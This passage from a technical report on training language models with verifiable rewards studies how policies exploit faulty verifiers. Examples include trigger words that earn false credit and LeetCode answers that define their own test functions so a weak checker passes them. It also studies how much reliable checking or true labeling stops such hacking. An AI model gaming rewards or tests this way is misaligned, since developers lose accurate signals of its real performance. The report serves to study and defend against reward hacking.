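| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | To solve the sums without the phrase |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | To use the phrase in correct solutions |

"Reason step by" and "let me verify" have almost the same conditional advantage but opposite outcomes. The policy used "let me verify" too rarely for the false credit to outweigh the reward for correct answers, and it stopped using the phrase. The phrases with a positive value led to plateaus whether they were common or not.

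Calculating conditional advantage requires true marks. A developer can work these out for sums, but someone would have to judge condolence letters independently first.

### Checking some of the steps

Egashira and colleagues next used the perfect checker on some steps and the faulty one on the rest. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten mostly turned the plateaus into delays. Where the planted error had caused a collapse, one step in ten only slightly slowed the collapse, but one in two prevented it.

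In most cases the policy kept its habit after the repair, putting the trigger into all its answers while also learning to solve the problem, so the faulty checker still ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer. Because the faulty steps then gave every answer the same reward, the policy learned only from the perfect steps. The habit is harmless in arithmetic, where a correct sum is still correct if it begins with "Certainly", but in a letter it may itself be a flaw.

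A related experiment made the trigger less reliable. When "python" earned false credit 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen's reward fell at first and began to recover after about step 100. When the rate was 50%, the policies ignored the trigger and learned almost normally.

The main results held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. But all of them come from one arithmetic task with planted errors, whereas a real verifier may have several weaknesses that depend on the prompt as well as the answer.

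### A threshold for the checked share

A simple model, developed for this report and not taken from a published study, helps to interpret these rates. Gupta and Joshi note that theory covers random errors but not yet the errors that a policy can exploit under GRPO.

Suppose that answers with some bad habit gain g in average advantage on each step that the verifier scores, and lose c on each step that the checker scores. If the checker scores a share p of the steps, the average push on the habit is:

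(1 − p) × g − p × c

The habit spreads when this is positive, which means when

p < g / (g + c)

With g = 0.5 and c = 1.5, the threshold is 0.25. At p = 0.1 the push is 0.45 − 0.15 = +0.30, so the habit spreads. At p = 0.5 it is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50, so the habit dies out. The collapsing error in the ETH Zurich experiment also spread at p = 0.1 and died out at p = 0.5, although any threshold between those two rates would fit the results equally well.

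The model also explains why some habits survived. If answers that begin with "Certainly" are right as often as other answers, c is zero and the threshold is 1, so no amount of checking removes the word. The same thing happened to "python" if the policy learned to combine it with correct solutions, because c then shrank.

The gain g isn't constant either, because false credit gives a smaller advantage as more answers in a group share the habit. The threshold is therefore most useful for predicting whether a habit will take hold.

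Once a policy has collapsed, raising the share of checked problems does little. Every answer contains the trigger, so all of them get full reward on verifier-scored steps. Nearly all of them are wrong, so they get nothing on checked steps. When all the answers in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero. The Qwen policy trained with the "python" error was right 0.6% of the time. If its right answers were spread evenly over the problems, only about 2.4% of its groups of four would contain one. Even if every step were checked, only one or two of the 64 groups in each step would give the policy anything to learn from at first.

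### When the checks fall on other tasks

The ETH Zurich team used its reliable checker on the same kind of problem that the faulty checker scored. Nothing in an arithmetic problem showed which checker would score it, so the policy couldn't limit its habit to the steps that rewarded it. In a mixed run, the checker scores math and the verifier scores letters, which the policy can easily distinguish. It may learn to drop flattery from its proofs but keep it in its letters.

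Let k be the fraction of the penalty that carries over from the checked tasks to the others. The threshold becomes:

p < g / (g + k × c)

With k = 0.2 and the same g and c, the threshold is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625, so nearly two-thirds of the run would have to be checkable. Correcting the verifier on known answers also helps, because it makes the habit less rewarding and so lowers g. The last column shows the threshold if correction reduces g from 0.5 to 0.1.

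| Penalty that carries over (k) | Threshold with g = 0.5 | Threshold with g = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

When k is zero, training on math doesn't change how the policy writes letters, and the habit spreads as long as the verifier rewards it at all. A correction would stop the habit only if it removed the gain in reward entirely. It would also have to carry over from the verifier's judgement of math to its judgement of letters, and there is little evidence that it does.

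No study has measured k for a policy that trains on math and letters together. Chen and Pan's repair for image generators avoided the issue because their outside panel scored the same images as the verifier. This may be why scoring one image in 16 was enough.

### Choosing which answers to check

A developer can choose which answers to check, although the threshold model assumes that checks are random. Li, Wang and colleagues studied coding and arithmetic tasks with a weak checker that a policy can fool and a strong one that takes too many resources to run on every answer. In their LeetCode environment, for example, a response can define its own test function, which the weak checker then runs. They took policies that already cheated on about a quarter of their answers and trained them for 40 more steps, using the strong checker on about 30% of the answers that the weak one accepted.

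Their method checks whole groups of answers, starting with those in which the weak checker accepted the fewest, where a successful cheat has the largest advantage by the square-root rule. On LeetCode, cheating fell almost to zero within about ten steps in all three seeds. With the same budget rule and penalty but groups picked in random order, the policy was still cheating on 36 to 52% of its answers at the end. When single answers were picked at random, it was still cheating on 46 to 56%. Both random methods also used about twice as many strong checks.

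The size of the penalty mattered as much as the choice of answers. An accepted program earned 3.5 and a rejected one 0.5. Suppose a group has two cheats and two honest failures, and the strong checker catches both cheats:

| Reward for a caught cheat | Rewards in the group | Advantages of the two cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no strong check) | 3.5, 3.5, 0.5, 0.5 | +1, +1 |
| 0.5 (same as an honest failure) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
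| −2.5 | −2.5, −2.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −1, −1 |

A reward of 0.5 only stops the policy from learning to cheat more. With that reward, prioritizing the groups with the fewest accepted answers worked no better than choosing groups at random. In the threshold model, a harsher penalty raises c and so lowers the share of checks a run needs.

However, making penalties very large to compensate for rare checks can reduce accuracy. Another method picked answers to check at random and scaled up each penalty so that the average reward matched what checking everything would give. In the arithmetic environment, Countdown-Code, the penalty was −5.94 instead of −0.8. Cheating fell, but accuracy on held-out problems was 6 to 12 points lower than with the targeted checks. The team attributes this gap to the randomness of the updates, since a run that checked every accepted answer stayed within about two points of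 the targeted method, which used only 28% as many checks.

The same team also tested a quantity close to the threshold itself, the average push that a given checking method would put on cheating answers in a sample from the starting policy. In 33 of 39 runs, the sign of that push correctly predicted whether cheating would die out. Its size was a less useful predictor, and one method that scored better on the sample did worse in real training.

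A much smaller experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) compares three checking rates in runs of 320 training responses each. All three rates raised correctness and reduced cheating in each of five seeds, so the experiment does not establish a minimum checking rate.

### Buying labels for a fifth of the problems

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of true labels in a run without a learned verifier. They obtained correct answers for 20% of the math problems and used the policy's majority vote as the label for the rest. Their method, CARE, chooses which problems get correct answers. The table gives average accuracy on six math benchmarks.

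| Model size (parameters) | Votes only | True labels for a random 20% | True labels for 20% chosen by CARE | True labels for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 23.18 | 22.86 | 25.67 | 26.69 |
| 4 billion | 32.03 | 32.15 | 37.07 | 41.14 |
| 8 billion | 36.52 | 35.46 | 43.59 | 44.59 |

Labeling a random fifth of the training data was no better than labeling none of it, and those runs still collapsed. The table hardly shows the collapse, probably because the team judges each run by its best checkpoint.

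CARE favors problems where the voted label would mislead the policy most. It measures this by the distance between the advantages computed from the voted label and those computed from the true label. Suppose four answers to a problem are 9, 9, 7 and 5. The vote picks 9, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the right answer is 7, the true advantages are about −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 and −0.58, and the distance is 3.55. If none of the four is right, the true advantages are all zero and the distance is 2. By this measure, the true label is more useful when the policy has found the right answer but outvoted it than when it hasn't found the right answer at all.

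CARE can't know the true distance without the true label, so it trains two small classifiers to predict the distance from the policy's answers and internal activations. It keeps the voted labels that look reliable, gets true labels for the most misleading problems, and drops the rest.

Dropping problems with voted labels raises the share of true labels. In the best setting for the 4-billion-parameter model, CARE kept voted labels for a quarter of the problems. True labels then covered 20 of every 45 problems the policy trained on, or 44%, although the budget was 20%. The other selection methods, including random selection, also improved when the team dropped all their voted problems, so discarding untrustworthy data worked better than diluting it.

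With true labels for 40% of the problems, CARE matched full labeling on the smallest model. The team did not report this comparison for larger models. The result also depends on the true labels and the votes covering the same kind of problem, as in the ETH Zurich experiment.

### Task order and forgetting

Two runs with the same mixture of tasks can end up differently if the tasks come in a different order. In *Omni-Thinker*, Li, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,000 math problems, about as many coding problems, 5,500 general questions with reference answers and 6,650 creative-writing prompts. A program can check everything except the writing, so about four-fifths of the prompts were checkable. For writing, a fixed judge, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each answer with a reference and gave 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

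One run drew every batch at random from all four sets. Another trained on one set at a time, starting with coding, then math, general questions and writing. Both made three passes over the data.

| Benchmark average | Before training | All tasks mixed | One task at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 55.5 | 54.8 | 60.4 |
| General questions | 41.5 | 48.8 | 52.2 |
| Coding | 29.6 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Creative writing | 74.2 | 83.0 | 84.2 |

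Training on one task at a time won in every row. Its 5.6-point lead in math is less reliable than it looks, because more than half of it comes from AMC 2023, a set of 40 problems. Its 1.2-point lead in writing is too small to mean much, since it rests on two MT-Bench categories with only ten prompts each.

The team chose the order by measuring forgetting, the loss of one skill during training on another. They trained a separate copy of the model on each task and tested it on all four. The effect of training on task i on task j is:

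transfer = log(accuracy on j after training on i) − log(accuracy on j before)

Training on general questions lowered the writing score by about 15%, from 74.2 to 63.0. If the proportional drop is always the same, a model that reaches 78.4 in writing and then trains on general questions will fall to 66.6. Writing should therefore be trained last, so that no later training lowers the score. The best order runs from the skills that other training damages least to those it damages most.

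The assumption of constant factors predicted the best order's results fairly well, but it did not account for changes in randomness. Math and coding made the model's word choices more predictable on every task, while writing made them less predictable. The team thinks this added randomness hurts performance on general questions when they come after writing. They tested this by training on general questions with a sampling temperature of 1.2 instead of 1.0, which makes word choice more random, and accuracy dropped from 51.4% to 13.9%.

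The last phase of this schedule contains no checkable tasks, so the judge alone sets the rewards and there are no known answers to correct a verifier. Li, Zhou and colleagues didn't update their judge, so their results don't show whether a co-trained verifier would drift in that phase. If it did, the order that best protects the policy's writing from being forgotten would also leave that drift uncorrected. Replaying some known-answer problems during the writing phase would be a natural compromise, but they didn't test it.

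### Fixed, scheduled and responsive ratios

Most systems fix the ratio in advance. *Nemotron-CrossThink* (2025) compares six blends of training data, but Li, Zhou and colleagues describe its tasks as mostly checkable problems or multiple-choice questions, so the comparison reveals little about the balance between checker and verifier. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) comes closer. It uses a checker for math and a reward model for open-ended instructions in the same training step, and compares this with training on either kind alone. That comparison can show whether mixing helps, but not what share of the training must be checkable. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the same mixture in every run and leaves the study of data ratios to future work.

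A schedule changes the ratio at times the developer sets beforehand. *Omni-Thinker* is an extreme example, starting with only checkable tasks and ending with none. *URPO* is a milder one, with a warm-up that leaves out open-ended prompts.

A responsive ratio would change with what the developer measures during the run. The targeted checks in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* do this to some extent. Their budget is a fixed fraction of the answers that the weak checker accepts, so the number of strong checks falls as cheating disappears. But the number would also rise as an honest policy solved more problems, because the weak checker would accept more answers. Chen and Pan's system responds more directly, because it consults its outside panel only when the verifier's scores drift.

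| Ratio | What researchers have tested | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Perfect checks on one step in ten and one in two; true labels for 20% and 40% of math problems; *URPO*'s mixtures | A range of shares with math checks and a co-trained verifier for open-ended tasks |
| Scheduled | One task at a time, against all tasks mixed, with a fixed judge | The same comparison with a verifier that trains during the run |
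| Responsive | Strong checks that decrease with accepted answers; panel scores that replace inflated ones | Adding known-answer problems when the verifier drifts on open-ended tasks |

The last cell would be the most useful to a developer of a mixed run. A simple version would compare the verifier with a panel of people on fresh letters every 50 steps and add math problems whenever agreement fell. It would need a sensible starting ratio, and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a test that could help to set one. The test measures how often a verifier prefers the worse of two texts, whose quality is known because their citations are exactly controlled. One verifier, which couldn't detect padding with unnecessary citations, chose wrongly about 21% of the time. A policy trained against it got nearly perfect scores while the true reward diverged from them. The test may be an unreliable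 guide, though, because error rates before training didn't predict the collapses that Egashira and colleagues observed.

The rule would also have to react quickly. Reddy and Karmakar's error signal at each refit gave almost no warning of the gap between learned and gold reward. If a developer notices a drop only after most letters share the habit, the verifier will by then give them nearly equal scores, and extra math problems may teach the policy little about letters. New human comparisons of those letters would address the problem directly, but people can only tell the letters apart if some still lack the habit.
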